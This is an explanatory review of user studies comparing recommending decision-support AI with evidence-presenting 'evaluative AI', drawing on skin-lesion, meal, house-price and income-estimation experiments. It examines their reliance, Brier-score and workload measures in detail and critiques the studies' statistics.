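# User studies comparing AI that presents evidence with AI that recommends

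## What are the two designs, and how are they scored?

Decision-support software helps a person choose among possible answers to a question, such as which disease a patient has, whether an applicant will repay a loan, or what a house will sell for. Most such software that uses machine learning is recommending AI, which displays the answer its model ranks highest, often with a confidence figure or some reasons. Evidence-presenting AI displays the evidence for and against the possible answers without recommending one. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this design in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He called it "evaluative AI" and also described it as "hypothesis-driven", where a hypothesis is one of the possible answers. His position paper included no experiment, and the first direct comparison of the two designs appeared in 2024.

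### One lesion, three displays

Miller's own illustration is a skin lesion. A doctor has an image and a few facts about the patient, and the software has cut seven possible diagnoses down to three: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. (He concedes that a real system would hardly end up with this trio, because actinic keratosis is quite different from the other two.)

A recommending AI shows the doctor the diagnosis "basal cell carcinoma" and, beneath it, the reasons: the lesion is on the back, its colour fits, it has scarring, and it sometimes bleeds. She can accept or reject the diagnosis. If she suspects melanoma, the display gives her at most some reasons why it isn't melanoma.

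An explanation-only design shows her the same four reasons but hides the diagnosis they explain. She has to infer what they point to, which is easier with some reasons than with others. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" makes it almost obvious which of two meals contains more fat. It is much harder to judge a house's price from plus and minus signs beside six of its features, with no indication of whether the signs mean a high price or a low one.

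With an evidence-presenting AI, she can open each of the three diagnoses. Basal cell carcinoma now comes with the four observations that support it and three that count against it: the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour. Melanoma and actinic keratosis have their own lists, and nothing on the screen marks any diagnosis as the best one.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built all three designs for one task, in which lay people judged whether a house would fetch a low, medium or high price. Their recommending version showed the predicted price band and the evidence for and against it, so it was more candid than the one-sided explanation that Miller criticizes. Their explanation-only version showed the same evidence without naming the band. Their evidence-presenting version gave the evidence about all three bands and no prediction. Going from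 the recommending version to the evidence-presenting version therefore changes two things, because it removes the prediction and adds evidence about the other bands. The explanation-only version makes only the first change, so including it in an experiment helps separate the effects of the two.

Even when the prediction is hidden, a participant can usually guess it if one band has only pluses.

### Why Miller wanted the recommendation gone

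Miller begins with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is, confident or not, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you have in mind and responds with evidence for and against it, but never gives you an answer. In a survey at a talk shortly before Miller's paper appeared, three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence for Prudence, because people at a talk may like the idea of Prudence and still want Bluster at the end of a long shift, and their preference doesn't show which friend leads to better decisions.

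The serious argument against recommendations is that people respond to them badly in two ways. Some anchor on the recommended answer, looking for whatever supports it and following it even when it is wrong. Others distrust the software and reject its good advice along with the bad. Miller attributes much of both problems to fixation, the habit of gathering evidence about one hypothesis and neglecting the rest. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help users notice faulty reasoning, but the usual explanation argues for the recommended answer and against all the others. A doctor who finds it unconvincing gets no help with the diagnosis she had in mind.

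Miller also thinks that explanations give the user the wrong problem to solve. A doctor faced with symptoms uses what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abductive reasoning, in which she forms hypotheses that would account for the symptoms and then judges how plausible each one is. When software explains a recommendation, she also has to work out why it produced that output. Evidence about the diagnoses helps her directly with the original problem.

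He draws on research into how experts decide, including Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on an initial diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If that holds more widely, the most useful thing to show users is the evidence against what they currently believe, which a conventional explanation leaves out.

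From this Miller derives a fairly demanding framework:

- The software narrows the options to a manageable set without picking one. It might highlight every diagnosis whose probability comes close to the top one, while keeping the probabilities themselves off the screen.
- For each remaining option it presents evidence on both sides, however likely or unlikely the model rates that option, and it lets the user weigh any two options against each other.
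- The user controls which hypotheses to explore, and when.

Experiments have tested parts of this. For instance, Le and colleagues fixed the possible answers at three price bands, so their software did not need to narrow them down.

Miller limits his claim to decisions with medium or high stakes, made rarely enough that there is time to explore, by people who will answer for the outcome. He accepts that recommendations may remain the best tool for decisions at scale. He also admits that users who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that his design will probably take more mental effort and please people less. But he points out that the experiments showing lazy use of explanations mostly recruited members of the public with little at stake, and experts may behave differently.

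### Two earlier experiments with meals

Miller drew on two earlier pieces of work that modified the recommendation design. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some conditions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Other conditions used a "cognitive forcing function", an interface meant to make people think before they rely on the software. Participants in these conditions had to make a decision first and could then revise it, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to request it.

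On meals where the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with forcing, and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. It also reduced the share of wrong suggestions that participants followed from 64% to 48%.

Across all meals, though, participants were correct about as often with the forcing designs (57%) as with the immediate ones (56%), and much more often than unaided participants (42%). Forcing must therefore have lost some right answers on the meals where the AI was right. Participants also rated the forcing interfaces as more complex. Miller still counts these designs as Bluster because they eventually give a recommendation and explain only that recommendation.

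Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested explanations without a recommendation. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a given nutrient, and each nutritional fact came up in three questions: one to test what they already knew, one with help, and one to test what they had learned. A recommendation plus an explanation improved the decisions people made with help but produced no measurable learning. The same was true when people decided first and then saw the AI's advice. When 221 participants got the explanation alone, they both decided better and learned, and a repeat with 300 people had the same result.

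Gajos and Mamykina take the learning as a sign that people had processed the explanation, which is plausible. But their experiment can't show how people respond to bad advice, because the AI was right every time, although participants were told it was right "most of the time but not always".

### Where explained recommendations stand in 2026

Explanations have become more fluent since then because language models now write them. *Nature Medicine* published a large test of such explanations on 4 August 2026. Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), where the lead author works, summarises the test in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The following figures come from an earlier preprint on the same experiments, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

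In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged, with and without AI, whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Every participant saw its prediction and confidence. Some saw nothing more, while others also got a heat map of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it.

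That average conceals two opposite effects. With the written explanation, accuracy went up by 13.4 percentage points on images where the AI was right and down by 21.1 points where it was wrong. With the bare prediction the figures were 8.6 up and 14.6 down. The prose made people follow the AI more, whether or not it deserved it. (The difference between the formats is not overwhelming: the extra loss from written explanations reached p = 0.035, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four.)

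Lay people did better with the AI because it was usually right, as Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, told Adam Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. They gained 13.4 points on the ten images the AI got right and lost 21.1 points on the two it got wrong, which averages out to a gain of about 7.7 points. If the effect per image stayed the same, an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time would have left them worse off than no AI.

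The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in free text. Their first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it, and wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this resilience to expertise, but low baseline accuracy could also explain it, since doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time on their own could copy many wrong predictions without that figure falling much. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for the role of expertise, because the students deferred more. However, "deferential" here means that a participant was right only on images where the AI was right, and a doctor can fit that description without ever copying a mistake.

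Final accuracy was the same whether participants saw the AI's answer before or after forming their own, so the order mattered less than the publicity suggests. However, deference rose by 19 points among doctors who saw the AI's answer and written explanation first. Among lay people, the rise averaged 8.4 points and was not statistically significant. According to Zewe, the researchers suggest that users might commit to a diagnosis first and that the AI could then point out other diagnoses to consider. This approach is close to Prudence, but none of the study's experimental conditions tested it.

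### Counting reliance

The skin study shows why accuracy alone is a poor score for these designs. Researchers therefore split the cases by whether the AI was right, and Le and colleagues compute two fractions for each participant:

*Overreliance* = wrong AI answers that the participant also gives ÷ all wrong AI answers

*Underreliance* = right AI answers from which the participant departs ÷ all right AI answers

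Suppose the AI gets 6 of 12 cases wrong and 6 right. A participant who gives the same answer as the AI on 4 of the cases it got wrong, and a different answer on 1 it got right, has an overreliance of 4/6, or 67%, and an underreliance of 1/6, or 17%. Her answers match the AI's on the other 5 cases it got right, so those are correct. On the 2 cases where she avoided the AI's wrong answer, she may have found the right one or made a different mistake, so her total is between 5 and 7. Avoiding the AI's error guarantees a correct answer only when there are two possible answers.

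Neither fraction means much without the other. Someone who contradicts the AI every time has 0% overreliance and 100% underreliance, and someone who always follows it has the reverse. The overall score of a participant who always follows the AI equals the AI's accuracy, which the experimenter sets. That score would be 83% with the AI that Xu and colleagues gave lay people, 75% in the meal-photograph experiment, and 50% in the house-price experiment, where the AI was wrong on half the questions by design. A design that discourages agreement will therefore look better in an experiment with many AI errors than it would with a more accurate AI.

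When the AI's prediction is hidden, "overreliance" can only mean that the participant gave the same wrong answer as the AI without having seen it. She may have reached that answer without help, which is one of several reasons to doubt the measure.

### Scoring confidence and workload

Some experiments ask people how sure they are, and the Brier score turns the reply into a number. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

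*Brier score* = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong. An answer given with 50% confidence scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the error gives people a reason to report their confidence honestly. If a person's true chance of being right is p and she states c, her expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when c equals p. Someone who is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 on average if she states 70% confidence and 0.30 if she claims certainty. A better Brier score can therefore come from better answers or from more modest confidence in the same answers, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

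Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Participants rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they did, effort and frustration. Each scale runs from 0 to 100, and higher numbers mean a heavier load or, on the performance scale, a worse result. In the original procedure, participants also compare the scales in pairs, choosing which contributed more to the load, and these choices determine each scale's weight in the total. Many researchers skip this step and take the plain average, so ratings of 70, 10, 40, 30, 60 and 30 give a workload of 40.

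Not every study uses it. Buçinca and colleagues instead asked participants to rate their agreement with the statement "I found this task difficult" on a five-point scale. Both methods measure how hard the task felt, so a participant who copies the AI without thinking may well rate the task as easy.

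## Does replacing the recommendation with evidence reduce overreliance?

Replacing the recommendation with evidence reduced overreliance in Le and colleagues' house-price experiment. Participants who saw the AI's recommendation gave the same wrong answer as the AI on 74% of the houses it got wrong. That fell to 53% among participants who saw evidence about every price band but no recommendation. It was 54% in another group, who saw only the evidence behind the hidden recommendation, so the drop came from hiding the recommendation. The additional evidence about the other price bands helped people keep using the AI when it was right, which may matter more.

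Miller was one of the four experimenters, so people who favoured the idea ran this test. But they published figures detailed enough to check, and two of their formulas need checking.

### Twelve houses in Iowa

The houses come from a public dataset of sales in Ames, Iowa. Le and colleagues sorted the sales into low, medium and high price bands, kept 640 houses in each band, and trained a model on 80% of the houses. Participants saw six features of each house: construction quality (out of 10), age, location (out of 4), the state of the kitchen, fireplaces, and whether it had central air conditioning. They divided 100 points among the three bands according to how likely each seemed, and the band with the most points counted as their answer.

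The 302 participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The study randomly assigned 102 of them to the recommending group, 99 to the explanation-only group and 101 to the evidence group. Everyone worked through three practice houses with model answers and then judged the same 12 houses in random order. They received £4, plus £2 if they got at least nine houses right.

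The written instructions gave no dollar limits for the bands, so a participant in the UK or Australia had to work out what counted as "high" in Ames from the practice houses and the AI's evidence.

Le and colleagues chose the 12 houses so that the AI was right on six and wrong on six. In each half, the model's predictions were fairly certain for three houses and uncertain for the other three. They measured certainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one band and high when it spreads the probability out. Fairly certain predictions had an entropy below 0.3. If they used natural logarithms, that means the model gave the most likely band a probability of at least about 91%.

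The model assigned very high probabilities to its predictions for six houses, and three of those predictions were wrong. A well-calibrated model would be wrong on fewer than one in ten such houses. Participants did not know this. The instructions warned them only that the decision aid could sometimes be wrong about the evidence and that they might want to rely on their own intuition in some cases.

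### From a feature to a bar

A chart showed each feature as a bar, blue if the feature supported a price band and red if it counted against it. The bar's length was the feature's weight of evidence, a quantity the statistician I. J. Good had written about decades earlier. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) proposed using it to explain machine-learning models' predictions, partly because people explain things differently from how such software usually does. Le and colleagues took their version from a follow-up, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021).

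For the high band, the formula is:

*weight of evidence* = log [P(feature | high price) ÷ P(feature | any other price)]

If 40% of high-priced houses have a certain feature and 10% of all other houses have it, the ratio is 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so the feature gets a blue bar of that length. If the percentages were reversed, the bar would be red and equally long. A feature equally common in both groups gets no bar.

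The logarithm lets the bars be added together. The three bands are the same size, so a house starts with odds of 1 to 2 of being in the high band. The feature multiplies those odds by 4, which makes them 2 to 1 and raises the probability from 33% to 67%. If the house also has a feature found in 15% of high-priced houses and 30% of the others, that feature's weight is log 0.5, or about −0.69. The two bars then sum to 0.69, so the odds fall to 1 to 1 and the probability to 50%.

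A feature can support two price bands, because the formula compares each band with the other two combined. If 40% of low-priced houses, 40% of medium-priced houses and 10% of high-priced houses have a feature, it gets a blue bar for both low and medium. A participant who looks at only one of those charts can easily overestimate how strong the evidence is.

To estimate the percentages, Le and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as independent of one another within each band. Features of real houses aren't independent. A well-built house probably has a good kitchen too, and the model counts both in full. In the extreme case, where two features with a weight of 1.39 carry exactly the same information, the model multiplies the odds by 16 instead of 4 and arrives at 89% instead of 67%. This double counting can make the model give a wrong answer a very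 high probability, while the bars it displays still look convincing.

The AI predicted the band with the highest probability. Because the bands were equally common, this was almost always the band whose bars had the largest sum. The match is not exact with three bands, because features that are independent within each band may not be independent when two bands are combined. The evidence group could therefore, in principle, have recovered almost every hidden prediction by adding up the bars, and anyone who did this consistently would have had an overreliance close to 100%.

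To do better than the model, a participant has to bring in something that the bars leave out. Le and colleagues write this as a multiplier on each bar, which stands for how important the user thinks the feature is:

*total for a band* = sum over features of (importance × weight of evidence)

The paper gives the example of a doctor examining a skin image in which dense hair carries a lot of weight. Hair has nothing to do with the diagnosis, so she sets its importance to zero. In the experiment, all three groups were told that construction, age and location mattered more than the kitchen, fireplaces and air conditioning, because an owner can't easily change the first three. The bars didn't reflect this, so participants had to discount the minor features in their heads.

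### What hiding the prediction did

Le and colleagues report these averages, except for the third row, which is 100% minus underreliance.

| | Recommending group | Explanation-only group | Evidence group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance (same answer as the AI when it was wrong) | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance (different answer when it was right) | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Same answer as the AI when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
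| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The scores were not normally distributed, so Le and colleagues used rank-based tests, first a Kruskal–Wallis test across all three groups and then Mann–Whitney tests on each pair. Overreliance was lower in the explanation-only and evidence groups, which saw no recommendation, than in the group that saw one (p < 0.001 for each comparison). It did not differ detectably between the explanation-only and evidence groups (p = 0.946). Underreliance differed between all three pairs of groups (p = 0.001 for recommendation versus evidence, p < 0.001 for the other two).

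The explanation-only group separates the effect of hiding the prediction from the effect of adding evidence about the other two bands. Hiding the prediction alone lowered overreliance by about 20 percentage points and raised underreliance by about 23. Adding the evidence then left overreliance unchanged and lowered underreliance by about 17 points, reversing roughly 70% of the increase.

Part of the fall in overreliance is almost automatic, because people can't copy an answer they don't see. It is more informative to compare how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. The recommending group agreed 8 points more often when the AI was right (82% against 74%), and the evidence group 22 points more often. The difference was less than 5 points in the explanation-only group, so those participants were losing track of the advice more than they were resisting bad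 advice.

Reduced overreliance seems to be the experiment's best result for evidence-presenting AI. Participants who were shown evidence agreed with the AI less often than those who were given recommendations, and were much more selective about when they agreed. The experiment had no unaided control group, so we don't know how much of this selectivity they would have shown without AI.

The practice houses may help explain why the explanation-only group struggled. One was 58 years old, with average construction, a poor kitchen and two fireplaces, and all six of its bars were blue. The model answer for the evidence group was to choose "medium" because every bar for "medium" was positive. The explanation-only group had to work backwards to the hidden prediction. They had to rule out "high", because the construction was only average, and "low", because then the house's age would have had a longer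 bar and the fireplaces a red one, which left "medium".

Participants had to solve 12 more of these logic puzzles. In Gajos and Mamykina's meal experiments, where hiding the recommendation had helped, the explanation led to the answer much more directly. Le and colleagues give this difference as a likely reason their explanation-only group did so badly.

The difference for the typical participant was smaller than the averages suggest. Median overreliance was 67% in both the recommending group and the evidence group, or four of the six houses the AI got wrong. The groups differed mostly at the extremes. In the recommending group, at least a quarter of participants gave the AI's wrong answer on all six of those houses, and everyone did so on at least two. In the evidence group, at least a quarter did so on two or fewer. Median underreliance was also the same in these two groups, at one house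 out of six.

After the 12 houses, participants rated the decision aid on scales from 0 to 10. The explanation-only group gave the worst ratings for trust, feeling in control and willingness to use the aid often. The recommending group and the evidence group did not differ significantly on any of these. This is mildly disappointing, because Miller's proposal was supposed to leave people feeling that the decision was theirs. Le and colleagues point out that each participant saw only one design and so had nothing to compare it with.

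No group in the experiment saw the prediction together with the evidence for all three bands, so the full evidence might have made people just as selective even with the recommendation still on the screen. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) later included such a group, in a different task.

### Were the decisions better?

Le and colleagues conclude from the Brier score that the evidence group made more accurate decisions. They do not report how many houses each group got right. We can estimate this from the reliance figures, but the estimate depends on how the researchers counted, which is ambiguous.

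The paper's formula for overreliance doesn't quite match its verbal definition. The formula counts every case in which the AI and the participant are both wrong, even if they made different mistakes. If the AI's answer is "low", the participant's is "medium" and the house is in the high band, the formula counts the case as overreliance, although it doesn't meet the verbal definition.

If the study used the formula, overreliance is the error rate on the six houses the AI got wrong and underreliance is the error rate on the other six, so each group's accuracy can be calculated from the two. The recommending group would have got 54% of the houses right, the explanation-only group 52% and the evidence group 61%. The evidence group's gain over the recommending group is a respectable one of a little under one house in 12.

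If they used the verbal definition, these percentages are only upper limits, because some of the people who avoided the AI's wrong answer will have picked the other wrong one. Accuracy could then be anywhere from 41% to 54% in the recommending group and from 38% to 61% in the evidence group, so nobody could tell from the reliance figures which group did better.

The Brier score has a similar problem. The printed formula uses one stated likelihood per house, but each participant stated three, one for each band. The natural reading is that Le and colleagues used the likelihood of the band she chose. (One remark in the paper doesn't fit this reading. Le and colleagues mention a perfect score for a wrong answer with a likelihood of 0%, and the band with the most points always has at least a third of them.)

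If the natural reading is right, a participant could score 0.25 without looking at the houses by always giving 50 points to any one band and 25 to each of the others, because 50% confidence scores 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. That is better than the average score in all three groups. If Le and colleagues instead averaged the squared gaps over all three bands, a participant who always split the points evenly would score 0.22, which is also better than all three averages.

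The comparison between the groups still has some value, because the evidence group covered more than half of the distance from the recommending group's 0.290 to the know-nothing 0.25. But participants in every group were far too confident for how often they were right, as you would expect when half of the AI's predictions are wrong and nobody has told the participants. "Better decisions" here therefore means a smaller penalty for overconfidence, not good judgement about houses. Participants also had no financial reason to state their confidence honestly, because the bonus depended only on which band got the most points.

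Le and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign that evidence made people confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, but a few more right answers could account for nearly all of the difference in scores, even with no change in confidence. If everyone had stated 75% confidence on every house, the accuracies of 54%, 52% and 61% would have produced Brier scores of about 0.29, 0.30 and 0.26, very close to the reported figures.

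The difference is also less certain than the one in overreliance. Comparing the recommending group with the evidence group gave p = 0.016 and an effect size r of 0.20, whereas the same comparison for overreliance gave an r of 0.45. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Le and colleagues mention no correction for testing three pairs of groups. The simplest correction, multiplying each p value by three, would give 0.048, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

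### What participants wrote about their choices

To find out how people used the evidence, Le and colleagues recruited 95 new participants for the same 12 houses and three displays, and asked them to explain their choice after each house. They ran this study separately because writing an explanation makes people think harder, which could have distorted the main experiment. For the same reason, the explanations may describe more careful decisions than participants in the main experiment made.

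After discarding 109 poor responses, the researchers had 1,031 explanations. They sorted these by whether the writer had used the AI's evidence, perhaps along with background knowledge, or had relied on the features of the house and ignored the evidence. An explanation could fit both categories.

The evidence group mentioned the evidence more often than either other group on 10 of the 12 houses. The explanation-only group often stopped using the bars and judged the house directly. People in the recommending group tended to use the features to check the AI, and one overruled it because "the house is very old which is overlooked by the model".

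This coding is fairly rough. It has no category for people who simply accepted the AI's prediction, and Le and colleagues don't report whether a second reader would have sorted the explanations the same way. The evidence group also had more evidence to write about. Still, the pattern fits the reliance figures, in which the explanation-only group behaved as if they learned very little from the bars.

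It is less clear whether people in general will read such evidence. Participants in the evidence group were asked to look at all three bands' charts, which they opened from a drop-down list. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), participants saw evidence only if they requested it. They made limited use of it, and their performance did not improve significantly.

The explanations also show that participants noticed when a decision was close. For house 6, the charts for "low" and "medium" both had substantial bars in each direction. One participant said the evidence for the two bands was about equal and chose "medium" because it was "overall more balanced". Another also chose "medium", after seeing in the same charts that the house's age counted heavily against "low". On another house, a participant weighted the features as the importance multiplier describes.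 The three major features all supported "high", and she gave less weight to the kitchen and fireplaces, which counted against it.

A participant in the recommending group would have seen only one chart, with no way of knowing that another band had equally good support. In this case, the evidence-presenting design provides information that a recommendation and its reasons leave out. A recommending AI could provide some of it by displaying its probabilities for all three bands, but Le and colleagues did not test that.

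### The house that misled everyone

House 9 had sold in the high price band. All six of its bars for "medium" were blue, and its chart for "high" contained strong red bars. Every participant chose "medium".

Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence", although nobody meant to deceive. The model was wrong about the house, and the bars came from the same probabilities as its prediction, so they reflected the mistake even when the prediction was hidden. Miller had hoped that people would benefit from seeing evidence against their favoured answer, but here the bars showed no evidence against the wrong answer and plenty against the right one.

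The training probably misled the evidence group. They had practised on a house with six blue bars for "medium" and learned from the model answer that they could be confident in choosing it. Anyone who applied that lesson to house 9 got it wrong.

In the main experiment, too, nobody in the evidence group avoided all six of the AI's errors, whereas at least one person in the explanation-only group did. This could have happened if the evidence misled everyone on just one house, though the published figures don't show whether it was house 9.

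Le and colleagues suggest that future versions could show how uncertain the evidence is. That should help with houses like number 6, where the model did not clearly favor one of two bands. It would do little for a house on which the model is confident but wrong, because the display would then present the misleading bars as reliable. A participant could still have judged house 9 correctly, but only if she knew something about prices in Ames that the six features and the blue bars did not show.

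## Do people decide better when they choose which evidence to see?

Choosing which evidence to see did not help people in an experiment that Jaroslaw Kornowicz of Paderborn University ran in October 2024 and reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. Participants who could open the evidence on request gave worse estimates, on average, than any other group, including people with no AI. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but Kornowicz, who registered the experiment before collecting data, had predicted that the evidence-on-request group would do best. The result seems to conflict with Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, in which the evidence group scored better than the group given recommendations.

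The figures below come from the November 2024 preprint of Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. Kornowicz repeated them in his 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Human Integration in AI*, and the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* published the paper later that year.

### Four people and their pay

The study recruited its 375 participants from Germany through Prolific and was in German. Each participant judged four real people from the Socio-Economic Panel, a large German household survey. For each person, they read 20 characteristics, such as age, height, part-time work, smoking and satisfaction with life. They then used a slider to estimate the likelihood that the person's net income was above the median, which the instructions gave as €1,615 a month. They learned how well they had done only after the fourth person.

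Each participant received £3 and could earn up to £6 more, depending on their Brier score. Leaving the slider at 50% every time gave a score of 0.25 and no bonus. Kornowicz kept the cases few and the bonus high because Miller had intended his design for infrequent decisions with something at stake, though £1.50 per case is still a small amount.

The bonus could not fall below zero, which rewarded some overstatement of confidence. For example, if the bonus falls linearly as the score worsens, a participant with a 70% chance of being right about each person earns about £1.51 on average by stating 70% and about £1.83 by stating 85%. All the groups had the same incentive, so it probably made the scores noisier without favouring any one display.

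The AI was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted characteristics and converts the total into a probability. Each participant's four people came from a pool of 20, and the AI's probability fell on the correct side of 50% for 15 of them. Participants with AI help read that the AI was correct 77% of the time, whereas Le and colleagues' participants knew much less about their AI.

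Kornowicz assigned participants at random to five groups:

- One group had no AI.
- The recommendation group saw the AI's probability, for example 73%.
- The displayed-evidence group saw arguments for and against a higher income side by side, with no probability.
- Another group saw both the probability and the arguments.
- The evidence-on-request group saw two buttons, one for each side of the argument, and nothing else from the AI until they clicked.

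He called only the version with buttons "Evaluative AI", because Miller wanted users to decide what to explore and when. The version that displays the evidence is also AI that presents evidence, so the experiment tests the idea in two forms.

### How a characteristic becomes an argument

The evidence came from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. SHAP takes the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output, and divides that difference among the person's characteristics. In general this means averaging over every order in which the model could learn the characteristics. For a logistic regression there is a much shorter formula, if one treats the characteristics as independent:

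*contribution* = coefficient × (this person's value − average value)

Suppose having a university degree has a coefficient of 0.8 and 30% of people have one. A graduate's degree contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.56 to the log odds of a higher income. Not having a degree contributes 0.8 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.24, so characteristics a person lacks also get bars.

Kornowicz put the positive contributions in one bar chart and the negative ones in another. People in a pretest had not understood very well bar charts like those in the house-price experiment, so he also had GPT-4o, a language model, describe the numbers in a paragraph under each chart. The paragraphs graded each argument with words such as "strong", "medium" and "small".

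In his published example, the AI estimated a 73% chance that a person had an above-median income. The text lists eight arguments for a higher income, including being male, being tall and not working part-time, and nine against, including youth, smoking and having no degree. A participant who only counted arguments would lean towards "below", although the AI's estimate fairly clearly favoured "above". A participant who wasn't shown the recommendation had to compare 17 bars by eye to see that.

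The text also lists being divorced as a point against this person and being married as a point in their favour, which can't both apply. SHAP gives a value to "married" and to "divorced" whether or not the person is either, so GPT-4o may have dropped the "not" from "not married" or "not divorced". The mistake could also have come from translating the German screen into English for publication. One example doesn't show how common such errors were, but a participant who noticed this one would have had a good reason to stop reading.

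This evidence was better than the house-price bars in one respect, because a regression fits all its coefficients together and so double-counts less than naive Bayes.

### The scores

| Group | Participants | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Mentioned at least one characteristic afterwards | Average number mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 92% | 3.08 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 66% | 2.01 |
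| Evidence displayed | 64 | 0.185 | 59% | 1.69 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 51% | 1.89 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 55% | 1.59 |

Brier scores did not differ significantly across the five groups (Kruskal–Wallis test, p = 0.154), so Kornowicz rejected his hypothesis that evidence on request would lead to the best decisions.

The five displays may still differ in how well they help people decide. The AI's Brier score for the 20 people was 0.178, only 0.022 better than the average of participants who worked alone, so someone who copied the AI every time could expect to gain no more than that. With 62 to 91 people in each group and widely varying scores, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.05 or more between two groups. It would probably have missed even the benefit of copying the AI every time. Kornowicz suggests that the AI may not have been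 good enough to help.

The p-value of 0.154 already includes a correction for multiple testing, but the preprint doesn't say how large the correction was. If Kornowicz multiplied by three, for his three main hypotheses, the uncorrected value was about 0.05. The strict threshold in his sample-size calculation (0.005) suggests that he may have multiplied by ten, which would make the uncorrected value about 0.015. The overall result is therefore closer to borderline than 0.154 suggests, and it hints at an effect unfavourable to evidence on request.

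The most important comparison here is between evidence on request and evidence displayed, because the information was the same and only the buttons differed. The gap was 0.045 in favour of displayed evidence. The published averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.08, but the gap is no longer significant after correcting for the ten possible comparisons among the five groups. The buttons may have done harm, and there is no sign that they helped.

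A few people could account for much of it. Scores varied more in the evidence-on-request group than in any other. Each participant judged only four cases, so one wrong answer given with complete certainty adds 0.25 to that participant's average. The rank-based test Kornowicz used is less sensitive to such extreme scores than the averages are.

Unlike the house-price experiment, this study included a group that saw both the recommendation and the evidence. On average, that group did no better than people with no AI and somewhat worse than people who saw only the recommendation, though the latter difference could easily be chance.

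### Most people opened everything

Of the 91 participants with buttons, 57 (62.6%) opened both sides of the evidence for all four people. The other 34 were spread fairly evenly across the lower numbers of clicks, down to zero. Participants mostly clicked the two buttons within a few seconds of each other and took longer to click for the first person than for the later ones.

Kornowicz regards this as limited engagement. He suggests some participants distrusted an AI they had never seen at work, or decided the evidence wasn't worth their time. That may be true of those who skipped some of it, but those who opened everything every time used the two buttons about as fully as they could. We can't tell from the clicks whether people read the text they opened.

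Most participants clicked twice, after which the evidence-on-request display was the same as the displayed-evidence one. They were not choosing the evidence that mattered for a hypothesis they had in mind, which is what Miller had imagined. With two possible answers, they had hardly anything to choose between, because every argument for an income above the median is an argument against one below it. A doctor with three candidate diagnoses, by contrast, could look into the second and leave the third alone. We can therefore learn something from the experiment about putting evidence behind a button, but little about letting people follow up their own hunches.

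It would help to know whether the bad scores came from the 34 people who skipped some evidence. Even if they did, that would not show that skipping caused them, since people who skip evidence may also be less careful.

### What participants said they had done

After the fourth person, participants described in their own words how they had made their estimates. Kornowicz sorted the answers with help from GPT-4o. Almost everyone without AI mentioned at least one characteristic, compared with half to two thirds of people in the groups with AI. Participants without AI named about three characteristics on average, while the groups with AI averaged two or fewer. Both differences were significant for every group with AI.

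Kornowicz takes this as a sign of cognitive offloading, in which people let the AI do part of their thinking. He sees the same pattern with and without recommendations, which counts against a design meant to keep people thinking. But the pattern may instead reflect how participants described their decisions. A participant who writes "I compared the arguments for and against" has named no characteristic, even if she weighed a dozen of them, while a participant without AI has only the characteristics to write about. About half of the people in each group with evidence mentioned the AI, as did 38% of those who saw only the recommendation, but these differences were not significant.

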